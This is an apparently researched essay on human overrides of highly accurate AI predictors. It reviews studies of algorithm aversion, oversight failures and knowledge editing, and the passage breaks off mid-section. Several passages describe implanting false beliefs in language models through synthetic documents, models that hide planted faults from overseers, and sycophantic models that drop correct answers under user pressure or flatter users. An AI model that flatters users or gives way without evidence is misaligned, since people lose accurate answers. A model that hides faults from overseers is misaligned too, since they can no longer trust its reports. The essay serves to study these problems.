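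The trial counts against the idea that a model always outperforms the clinicians treating the patients. It also gives no sign that the clinicians knew anything useful that the model lacked, although they spent an average of about four hours treating each patient. But the trial had only about 130 patients, too few to rule out a modest advantage for the model or a modest contribution from the clinicians.

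### A predictor far better than its overseers

The algorithms in these studies were only moderately better than the people who used them. About a fifth of the radiologists were more accurate than the X-ray model, and a tenth of the judges improved on the bail algorithm. If a predictor were much more accurate than all of its overseers, overrides of the same quality would reduce accuracy more.

The radiologists also had access to the clinical history, which the X-ray model did not receive because privacy law and practical obstacles make such records difficult to use in training. A more general predictor like the Scientist AI could in principle receive that history too, with the laboratory results as measurements and the doctor's notes as communication acts. Radiologists would then have less information that the predictor lacks, and so fewer good reasons to override it.

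In an experiment like this one, researchers would find it hard to recognise an AI that was far more accurate than its overseers, because they measure accuracy against human opinion. If the AI had detected a disease that the five specialists missed, the study would have counted its answer as wrong and a radiologist who rejected it as right. Researchers can avoid this problem when they can check predictions against actual events, as in forecasting tournaments.

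The studies also provide little evidence about undiscovered faults. The radiologists learned about the AI's performance before they began, and none of the experiments tested whether people would catch a model that someone had tampered with, or one that had learned to give false answers on questions nobody could check. The results show how overrides affect accuracy when an algorithm works roughly as its record suggests. Supporters of an unconditional override want it mainly for times when the algorithm doesn't work that way, so they could accept every result above and still think the override is worth the lost accuracy.

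The radiologists and judges in these studies replaced the algorithm's answers with their own, one case at a time. They did not change the algorithm's beliefs, so a bad override in one case did not affect its next prediction.

Overseers may also override predictors less often as the predictors improve. In the embolism study, the share of flags that radiologists rejected fell by more than half within two years. If people respond the same way to much better predictors, their rarer overrides will lower accuracy less, but will also give them fewer chances to stop a serious error.

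## Can people tell when the predictor is wrong?

An override protects people only if the predictor is wrong. Overseers who reject 10% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones do no better than if they chose at random. The useful measure is the rate at which overseers reject wrong answers divided by the rate at which they reject right ones, which is the likelihood ratio of an objection. It was 6 for the imaginary overseers who objected to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Real overseers may have a much lower ratio, partly because some common reasons for overriding have little to do with whether the answer is wrong.

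### Why people override

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens to people's trust when they watch an algorithm make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Before the main task, some made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's. They earned a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

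The model beat the people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had watched it do better than the human. The same thing happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, drivers may stop trusting a GPS that picks a slow route, though they usually excuse themselves for doing the same.

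Overseers who react this way will override more often after a visible error, regardless of the next answer. These overrides are about as likely when the predictor is right as when it is wrong, so their likelihood ratio is near 1.

People also seem to want some control for its own sake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) offered 288 people a model that predicted students' results on a maths test, and told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% if they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those who could adjust each forecast moved it by less than 5 percentiles on average.

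In another study in the same paper, the size of the permitted change made no difference to how many people chose the model. People who expected to find large errors should care how far they can move a forecast, so these participants probably weren't thinking of particular errors they wanted to fix.

Laypeople can also give an algorithm's advice more weight than equivalent advice from a person, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation*. Giving it too much weight is called automation bias. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasts of uncertain outcomes, such as students' grades, and automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault from a cockpit, where someone could in principle establish the right answer. A general predictor would answer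 both kinds of question, so its overseers could be too suspicious of some answers and too trusting of others.

In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions of reoffending are correct. Some of that agreement may be justified, since most of the predictions may be correct predictions of low risk. But the officials see the system's assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without recording their own judgement. The paper suggests that this makes them more likely to go along with the system.

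### Overriding to look skilled

Workers sometimes override an algorithm to impress their employer. In Weitzner's mathematical model, a worker predicts one of two equally likely outcomes after seeing an algorithm's forecast. The employer sees both forecasts and, later, the outcome. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm and unskilled workers are less accurate, but only the worker knows whether he is skilled.

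The company wants unskilled workers to always follow the algorithm. If they did, every override would come from a skilled worker, so anyone could appear skilled just by overriding. Unskilled workers would therefore start to override too. In Weitzner's equilibrium, they do so just often enough that an override no longer improves their reputation on average.

In his numerical example, half of the workers are skilled. The algorithm is right 60% of the time, skilled workers 62% and unskilled workers 55%. If everyone behaved as the company wished, forecasts would be right 61% of the time. Instead, unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm override it more than 98% of the time, and accuracy falls to 58.5%, below the algorithm's own 60%. On these figures, a skilled worker's overrides are right 52% of the time and an unskilled worker's 45%, so an employer who sees one override learns little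 about whether the algorithm was wrong.

Weitzner considers showing the algorithm's forecast only to the worker, which would remove the motive. He doubts this is practical, because the people who maintain the algorithm will want to see its output. Hiding the forecast would also keep the employer from checking whether the overrides were any good.

Concern for reputation can also discourage justified objections, an effect the model leaves out. A toxicologist whose employer would blame her for delaying a trial has a reason to keep quiet even when she thinks the predictor is wrong.

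### Screeners who saw past a software fault

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence that people can avoid a machine's errors. Hotline staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gave reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records. The county later discovered that some of the records had reached the tool as zeros, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

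Staff's decisions matched the correct scores more closely than they matched the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated, and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported their choices. Of the cases staff investigated, the county later provided services in more than half of those with understated risk, but in only 15% of the others.

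The tool flagged the highest-risk reports, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one of these. They dropped 34% of all flagged reports without investigating, and 43% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. If a fifth of the flags were mistaken, staff must have dropped about 32% of the correctly flagged reports, so they were only about 1.4 times as likely to drop a report when the flag was mistaken. Staff could also have had other reasons to drop a report, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

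So staff were better at noticing danger that the tool had missed than at dismissing its false alarms. A one-way veto that let them add investigations but not drop them would have kept the more successful kind of override, but it would also have subjected more families to investigations they didn't need.

Staff may never have realised that any score was wrong. They could listen to the call and read the records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They investigated reports that deserved a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, which is what we would expect if they judged these cases mainly from the calls and records. Those investigations still protected children, but they depended on information that the fault hadn't affected.

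The errors in the study all came from wrong input records, because a score counted as "correct" if the tool would have produced it from the right ones. The comparison therefore shows that staff could make up for bad inputs, but not that they could tell when the tool had drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate records.

### Monitors who left the worst advice alone

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found much worse oversight in an online prediction experiment with 292 people. Participants chose between equally accurate recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and being able to adjust recommendations made their final decisions less accurate.

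In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment on maths scores, letting people adjust the model's predictions raised accuracy because it persuaded them to use a model that was better than they were. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the human alternative was as good as the algorithm, so greater use of the algorithm couldn't compensate for bad adjustments. A company that already uses its predictor for every drug can't benefit from greater use either, so it should judge overrides only by how well they correct errors.

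Sele and Chugunova write in a summary of their study that the outcome probably depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how much the human monitor knows, and whether she can see and understand the inputs behind its recommendation. The Allegheny staff had the expertise and had access to the inputs.

Their success is unusual if Green is right that most research finds people unable to do what oversight policies ask of them. He also argues that requiring a person to review every decision can make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and can let its vendor and the agency blame front-line staff for its mistakes. He would therefore require agencies to get public approval before using an algorithm.

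His criticism is about people who review individual decisions as they arise. It applies to the toxicologist who disputes one estimate, but much less to a company's power to stop using a predictor after an investigation finds a fault.

### Checking a source that knows more

The Allegheny staff were reviewing decisions they could have made on their own, but overseers of a very capable predictor will often have to judge answers in fields they don't know. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this with 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions about surgery, two areas of law, and translation from the invented language Lojban. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always.

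For each question, participants gave a probability for each answer, saw the model's answer, and gave their probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI help and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for how to check its answer.

Participants who didn't see the model's suggestions got 74% of their final answers right, and those who did got 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting every suggestion would have given 75%. Participants were more confident in the model's answers after doing their research than before, even when those answers were wrong.

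Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants often wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. But some increase in confidence was reasonable. If a layperson's search turns up a serious objection to 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, finding none should raise her confidence from 75% to about 78%, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

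The research raised participants' confidence less when the model was wrong than when it was right, but they still seldom rejected a wrong answer. An organisation could treat a small rise in a reviewer's confidence as weak evidence against the answer, even if the reviewer accepts it.

The model's suggestions may have failed because many of them were poor. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions the model had got wrong and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People who use a predictor's own explanations to look for its mistakes could have the same problem.

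In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could talk to a language model answered more questions correctly than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they talked to the model least. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

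This strategy can produce impressive results even if the person has no skill at finding errors. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, and the model gets 70% of each group right. Together they get 79 right (30 + 49), more than either would alone. She corrects nine of the model's 30 errors without examining its reasoning, and misses the other 21. Once the model also answers her 30 questions correctly, she has no errors left to correct by this method.

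Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested, and most of their participants were not subject-matter experts. Specialists should do better in their own fields, at least while they still have knowledge that the model lacks.

### Learning to distrust a stated confidence

Overseers who can't assess an answer might still learn how far to trust the probability attached to it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people play 50 rounds of a game. In each round, an AI guessed which colour of dots was most common in a short animation and stated its confidence. The participant then judged whether the guess was right. The colours were actually equally common, so participants could learn only from the stated confidence and from feedback after each round.

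The AI was right half the time. For some participants, it was more confident when it was right. For others, its confidence was too high, too low, or usually higher when it was wrong.

| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

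People learned to correct for a predictor's overconfidence or underconfidence about as well as they learned to read the standard version. They had much more trouble when its confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. An ideal judge would have been right 97% of the time in every version.

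The reversed AI resembles an anti-expert, a source that favours whichever possibility is false. More than half of the participants adjusted to it within 50 rounds, which is encouraging. But the experiment made the fault easy to find, because the AI was wrong in about 25 of those rounds and participants learned of each error immediately. A calibrated predictor that always reported 98% would be wrong about once in 50 answers, and a drug company might wait years to learn which answer was wrong. Li and Steyvers expect people to find it harder to learn from delayed or missing feedback.

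### Ignoring a score is different from judging it

Experts can also avoid an algorithm's errors by giving it little weight. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and gave different scores to 73% of them. The researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. The officers didn't know which model it came from and saw no indication of how uncertain it was.

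When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, but since only about 4% of these applicants got in, the experiment can't rule out a modest influence.

The officers evidently didn't always follow the score, which is reassuring if the worry is automation bias. But reviewers who ignore a score also lose the benefit of it when it is right. The experiment also couldn't test whether officers recognised a bad score, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer to compare it with.

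### Whether the skill lasts

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined the Allegheny hotline after the tool arrived would do as well as those who had learned the job without it. Their data end in December 2017, 17 months after the county introduced the tool, which is too soon to answer the question.

Staff turnover could weaken oversight even if nobody's skill declined. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, fewer than a third of those who trained without the tool will remain after four years. If the original staff catch 60% of errors and their replacements catch 30%, the overall catch rate will fall from 60% to about 40%.

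If experienced reviewers come to accept more of a predictor's answers, as the radiologists who read scans for lung clots did, they may also get less practice at arguing against it.

An organisation could monitor how well reviewers spot the predictor's mistakes by giving them old cases with known outcomes and planting errors in some of the predictor's answers. It could also have them judge some current cases before they see the predictor's answer. That would keep them in practice and make their opinions more useful as evidence, because the predictor wouldn't have influenced them.

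### Errors people catch and errors they miss

People are best placed to catch an error when they have information the predictor didn't have. If the predictor received zeros in place of abnormal liver readings, a toxicologist can find the mistake by checking the laboratory's notebook. She can also supply a missing fact, as in the broken-leg case. She only has to compare the predictor's evidence with her own better evidence, so she doesn't need to understand how it reasons. Such errors rarely require her to override the predictor's belief, because she can correct its evidence instead.

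She is less likely to notice an error when the predictor has the right evidence but weighs it badly. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that people can easily see when an image classifier has labelled a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which children are at risk or which students will succeed. Recchia's participants often failed to find errors even when they spent 20 minutes looking. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to recognise misleading confidence only with constant feedback.

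Supporters of an unconditional override worry most about faults that distort the predictor's reasoning, which are among the hardest for people to see. Such a fault could make the predictor give a dangerous drug a 98% chance of being safe, even though every liver reading it received was correct. If the toxicologist has the same readings and no other reason for concern, she can't tell that drug from the safe ones with the same score.

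## Does a forced correction damage the predictor's other answers?

Overriding one of a predictor's beliefs may also change its other predictions, because its answers depend on one another. By contrast, when a judge overrules a bail algorithm, the decision doesn't affect the algorithm's next prediction.

Suppose a predictor gives a 90% probability to A, the statement that a new drug breaks down into harmless products. If A is true, it gives a 95% probability to B, the statement that the drug is safe for the liver. It must then give B a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and more if the drug could be safe for the liver even if A is false. Now suppose someone forces the probability of B to 10%.

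If nothing else changes, the answers contradict each other. A gambler who could trade at the predictor's probabilities would pay 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if B is true, and charge 85.5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A and B are both true. If he had to pay out on the ticket he sold, he would also collect on the one he bought, so he would make at least 75.5 cents whatever happened.

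To remove the contradiction, the predictor has to change another belief. If it keeps the 95%, the probability of A must fall to about 10.5% or lower (0.1 ÷ 0.95). If it keeps A at 90%, the 95% must fall to about 11% or lower. The person who forced B hasn't said which belief is wrong. She may think that the drug breaks down into something harmful, or that its supposedly harmless products damage the liver, and these views have different consequences for other drugs.

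### Jeffrey conditioning

Jeffrey's rule, which gave the 12% chance of disease for the test result read in the dark, is an orderly way to impose a probability. Philosophers call it *Jeffrey conditioning*. Standard Bayesian updating begins when someone becomes certain of a piece of evidence, and some Bayesians follow Jeffrey in extending it to evidence that is less than certain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. If someone moves the probability of B to *q*, every other statement X gets the probability

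new P(X) = *q* × P(X if B is true) + (1 − *q*) × P(X if B is false)

The two conditional probabilities on the right keep their old values. In the example, suppose the predictor also gives B a 50% chance if A is false, so that B starts at 90.5%. Forcing B to 10% then lowers A from 90% to about 52%, and the probability of B given A from 95% to about 18%. Both beliefs change because the rule keeps the probability of A given B fixed, but not the probability of B given A.

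It also adjusts the probability of everything correlated with B. The table uses the first drug again, whose probability the toxicologist wants to lower from 98% to 5%. The conditional probabilities are invented.

| Statement | If the drug is safe | If the drug is unsafe | Before the override | After the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close chemical relative is safe | 97% | 30% | 96% | 33% |
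| The animal study that found no damage was sound | 95% | 40% | 94% | 43% |
| The next flight from Boston will leave on time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the drug is unsafe, people should be more suspicious of its relative and of the animal study. If it is safe, the forced correction has caused three mistakes instead of one, and a colleague who asks about the relative next month will see 33% without knowing why. Entering the toxicologist's objection as evidence also affects other answers, but less strongly. It lowers the estimate for the drug to about 84% and for the relative to a little under 87%.

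Even a correct override can wrongly change the predictor's other answers. Suppose the toxicologist objects because a factory contaminated this batch. The estimate for the chemical relative should then stay near 96%, but Jeffrey's rule still lowers it to 33%, as if the drug were unsafe for the usual chemical reasons. The rule assumes *Rigidity*, meaning that the override leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey himself denied that this always holds.

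The company could prevent any spread by having the surrounding code replace only the one number. The relative would stay at 96%, but the published answers would then contradict each other. So with a perfectly coherent predictor, the company has to either let a correction spread or publish answers that contradict it. In real neural networks, a correction may spread to some related answers and contradict others. Researchers have mostly studied this in language models.

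### Editing one fact at a time

Early experiments, from before 2025, changed single facts by adjusting a model's weights. An edit might change Stephen King's citizenship from American to British. The model should then also answer that the capital of his country is London. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called such consequences *ripple effects* and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models also did worse on questions that were more logical steps away from the edited fact.

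Edits also changed facts they should not have affected. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that an edit tends to spread to whatever the network stores in similar parameters, even if it is logically unrelated to the edit or contradicts it. For example, if a network stored two drugs in similar parameters because their names looked alike, correcting a fact about one might change its answers about the other, even if the drugs were chemically unrelated.

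Newer methods preserve more of what the model knew, but they still get most of the logical consequences of an edit wrong. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The edited models got only 19% to 26% of the logically implied facts right, a category that *ChainEdit* (2025) describes as the most challenging. All three methods scored zero on one kind of two-step question, though a result that uniform may partly reflect the test. The oldest method, MEMIT, scored 7% on a measure of preserving existing knowledge, while the other two scored 100%. On a separate test of whether an edit changed only the intended relation, those two scored only 60% and 50%.

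### Edited beliefs against an exact posterior

These tests mark related answers right or wrong, but a predictor's overseers also need to know how far a related probability should have moved. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built an artificial world in which they could calculate this. They generated 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about people and things with known dependencies, such as the effect of where a person studied on their likely occupation. They trained a small language model from scratch on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences.

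They then edited the language model to accept a new claim, and gave the Bayesian model the same claim as evidence. In one version, they gave that evidence just enough weight to raise the claim's probability to at least 95%. The Bayesian model therefore shows what else an ideal predictor would believe if evidence had moved it as far as the override did.

The table covers edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, such as the person's occupation. Error is the average distance from the Bayesian model's probability.

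| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited statement: right answers | 90% | 100% |
| Edited statement: error | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Related statement, same subject: right answers | 97% | 1% |
| Related statement, same subject: error | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same kind of statement, other subjects: right answers | 91% | 90% |

The right answer had changed in all these cases, so a network that kept its old answers would score about zero. The fall from 97% to 1% therefore doesn't mean that the network lost anything it had learned. In one example, Hase and colleagues changed the claim about where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. The Bayesian model's best guess at her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the network's did not. The network also did not come to accept the sentence stating that the new claim was true.

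So the edit mostly failed to spread, which left contradictions. But the network was already incoherent before the edit. Its error on the related statements was 0.34, and its probabilities for logically connected sentences broke the basic rules of probability. It also had only 83 million parameters, and the researchers used only one editing method.

Hase and colleagues offer a reason to expect the same problem in larger models. Training a network to predict the next word doesn't require it to revise its beliefs when the world changes, so a few training steps towards one new answer may not lead it to revise its other beliefs. They also point out that people often can't say what an edit should imply. If the Moon were made of cheese, for example, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese, or someone might have lied about the rocks. A toxicologist who forces the predictor's answer to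 5% without explaining how the drug harms the liver also leaves it unclear, though less so, which other answers should change.

### Training a model on a false fact

Later researchers found a way to make a false belief spread. In *synthetic document finetuning*, they have one language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with narrow weight edits and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

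They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without asking about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Narrow edits again failed to carry over to these tasks. Models trained on the documents usually used the false fact, sometimes even on distant topics. For example, training on a false law of gravity changed one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

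The models also mostly kept these beliefs when told that their training had included something false, when given more time to reason, and when a second model argued against the beliefs for four turns. The exceptions were beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Models that had only read a false claim in a prompt also used it in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged.

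How far a belief spread depended on how the researchers taught it. Paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much less well on indirect ones. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents made little difference. A Scientist AI, by contrast, is supposed to weigh each statement by its source.

An implanted belief doesn't always have the wider effect its designers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system, as compatible with good behaviour. This training was meant to stop the model from becoming misaligned more generally when it learned to reward hack, but it didn't work. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when researchers trained models on political conversations,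 the models' views shifted less on questions less related to the training, but the training still affected a separate task on gender bias.

### Damage that ordinary tests miss

Training on a false fact can also change answers that have no logical connection to it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested 25 copies of a language model, each trained on documents about a different false fact. They asked the copies whether various things were real, including real minerals, rivers and companies and invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite.

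The average probability the model gave to the invented things being real rose from 1% before this training to 34% afterwards. The probability it gave to real things hardly changed, going from 95% to 96%, so the gap between real and invented things shrank from 93.8 to 62.0 percentage points. On standard tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, any change was too small to distinguish from noise, so a company that ran only those tests would have concluded that the forced correction had done no harm.

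Training a model on a false fact removed nearly all of its ability to recognise that falsehood, but only some of its ability to recognise others. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted the words expressing falsehood, such as "wrong", among the ten most prominent. The original model averaged 0.53 such words when it read a false fact. A copy trained on that fact averaged less than 0.01 when it read the same fact, but 0.32 when it read the false facts other copies were trained on.

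The training might have done this harm even if the facts had been true. The test of real and invented things didn't include copies trained the same way on a true fact, so it can't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of reading thousands of confident documents on one subject. Slocum and colleagues found a related problem, in which models mentioned their implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions. They attribute this to narrow training, and reduced it by mixing in ordinary web text and by marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix. Training on a true correction could probably cause the same problem.

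Putting a claim in the prompt seems to do less lasting harm than retraining the predictor. When Sutradhar and Roger's original model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. This resembles a communication act because a reader can see where the claim came from. A company can also remove the claim by leaving it out of the next prompt, whereas undoing retraining would mean restoring an earlier version of the predictor or training it again.

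### Learning from a weaker teacher's mistakes

Overseers can also force corrections by labelling many examples and training the predictor on the labels. If the predictor is more accurate than they are, it may copy their mistakes or answer correctly despite them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models copied some of the errors, but surprisingly, the strongest copied fewer than smaller ones did.

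The pattern of the mistakes mattered as well as their number. In simple simulations, the paper compared random errors with errors that the strong model could easily imitate. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 drugs and get 100 wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 90% of the labels are right for every kind of drug, and the predictor can learn the correct pattern. If the reviewers instead wrongly label as dangerous all 100 drugs that contain a certain chemical ring, the predictor learns that the ring is dangerous and will misjudge the next drug that has one.

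Theorists have since explained parts of this result. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that a strong model corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the effect as widely observed. In one of their simplified models, the strong model learns the easy parts of a task from the teacher and uses its earlier training for the hard parts.

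This is only partly encouraging for people who want to correct a predictor that knows more than they do. A student that ignores its teacher's mistakes may also ignore a correction that it wrongly takes for a mistake. A predictor also has to report the right probability, not just choose the right answer. Suppose a drug has a 98% chance of being safe and reviewers mislabel one drug in ten at random. They will label such drugs safe about 88% of the time, so a predictor that learns to match their labels will report 88%. It will still favour the right answer, but it will no longer be calibrated. Storing the labels as statements by reviewers would avoid this, if the predictor learned how often reviewers are wrong.

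### Giving way to a user's objection

People correct language models most often by disagreeing with them in conversation, and the models often give in too easily. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. That question contains almost no evidence, so a Bayesian predictor should barely change its beliefs in response, unless people tend to ask it when an answer is wrong.

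Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tracked sycophancy across 13 versions of models from five families. Before developers trained them to be assistants, models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with that training did. When the user proposed an alternative, most of these assistant models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

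Bayes' rule requires the opposite, because a firmly held answer takes stronger evidence to overturn. An overseer who relied on such a model couldn't treat its willingness to change an answer as a sign that it had been unsure. A user's persistence can also sway a model without new evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often a user's wrong opinion changed three models' answers to questions they had shown they could answer correctly, and found higher rates when the user repeated the opinion over several rounds.

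Current models still tell users what they want to hear. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they often did this in longer conversations. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced the problem in all eight, but it also made seven of them more likely to give replies that were too cold. About half of these new failures were severe.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model has enough room to finish reasoning, an objection leads it to correct wrong answers more often than to abandon right ones. When a length limit cuts the reasoning short, reducing either kind of change also reduces the other.

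Whether objections help overall also depends on how accurate the model already is. As with human overrides, a very accurate model has many right answers that objections could make wrong and few wrong ones to correct, so it has to be more selective about which objections it accepts.

Damage from a conversation usually ends with the conversation. It would last longer if developers trained the predictor on users' approval of its answers, which consequence-invariance rules out. This behaviour is rare before assistant training, which gives some hope that a predictor trained only to estimate what is true would not acquire it.

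### From language models to predictors

Nobody designed these models to report a Bayesian posterior, so a predictor trained for that purpose may not share their failures. If training made its answers coherent, a forced correction would be less likely to leave isolated contradictions. But the correction would also affect more of the predictor's other answers, whether it was right or wrong. Continued training on the original data might instead undo the correction or keep other answers from depending on it, as the critic of complete feedback argued.

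Most of these experiments also deliberately used false facts, to test how deeply a model would accept them. Overseers hope to supply true ones, and a true correction that spreads can repair errors nobody had noticed. Suppose each correction changes five related answers, improving them if it is right and making them worse if it is wrong. If overseers are right in 40% of their overrides, like the imaginary reviewers who lowered a predictor's accuracy from 90% to 87%, every ten corrections would improve 20 related answers and spoil 30. If they are right in 80%, every ten would improve 40 and spoil 10.

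An experiment could separate these effects by extending the method of Hase and colleagues. Researchers would train a predictor on an artificial world with exact posteriors, using the Scientist AI's distinction between measurements and communication acts. They would choose some statements on which it was right and some on which it was wrong, and correct each in four ways:

- by adding measurements to its data
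- by recording that a source of known reliability disagreed
- by retraining it to give the forced probability
- by replacing the number in the surrounding code

For each method of forcing a correction, researchers would compare true corrections with false ones. They would measure the predictor's error on the corrected statement, on related statements one, two and three steps away, and on unrelated ones. They would also need a copy retrained for the same time without any correction, to show how much damage comes from retraining alone. After more training on the original data, they would measure everything again to see whether the forced belief remained.

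Researchers should repeat the test on predictors with a planted fault, for example one that treats warnings from reliable experts as evidence of safety. If retraining fixed related answers that new measurements could not fix, supporters of belief overrides would have their best evidence so far. If even true corrections damaged unrelated answers, choosing better overseers would not prevent that damage. If false corrections did as much harm as true ones did good, and unrelated answers stayed the same, the effect of overrides on accuracy would depend mainly on how often the overseers were right.

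## Can a predictor's accuracy be checked where it matters most?

A predictor's track record covers only questions whose answers are known, and the question an overseer faces may be of a different kind. Ordinary gaps in the data can make the predictor look more accurate than it is, and so can deception, whether planted by someone or learned in training.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

People's decisions often determine which outcomes are observed. For example, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one sees what the defendant would have done if released. The observed cases can therefore differ systematically from the rest. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

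Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 drugs a 98% chance of being safe. That implies about 20 harmful drugs, but 60 of them damage the liver. Toxicologists review all 1,000 and veto 90, including 50 of the harmful ones. The company gives the remaining 910 to patients.

| | Safe | Harmful | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs rated 98% | 940 | 60 | 94% |
| Vetoed, so never tried | 40 | 50 | 44% |
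| Given to patients | 900 | 10 | 98.9% |

The company sees that 98.9% of the drugs it tried were safe and concludes that the predictor is well calibrated, or even a little cautious. The toxicologists' vetoes produced this good record, but nobody can see that, because the vetoed drugs never reach patients. If the company therefore abolishes the veto, the number of harmful drugs that reach patients will rise from 10 to 60.

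Selective labels can also hide excessive caution. If the predictor wrongly rates a safe drug as dangerous and the company drops it, there will be no patient outcomes to show the error. The company could learn more by testing a random sample of rejected drugs on liver cells, but it couldn't ethically give those drugs to patients.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

Decisions can also change the outcomes that people do observe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for people who don't need to be in hospital.

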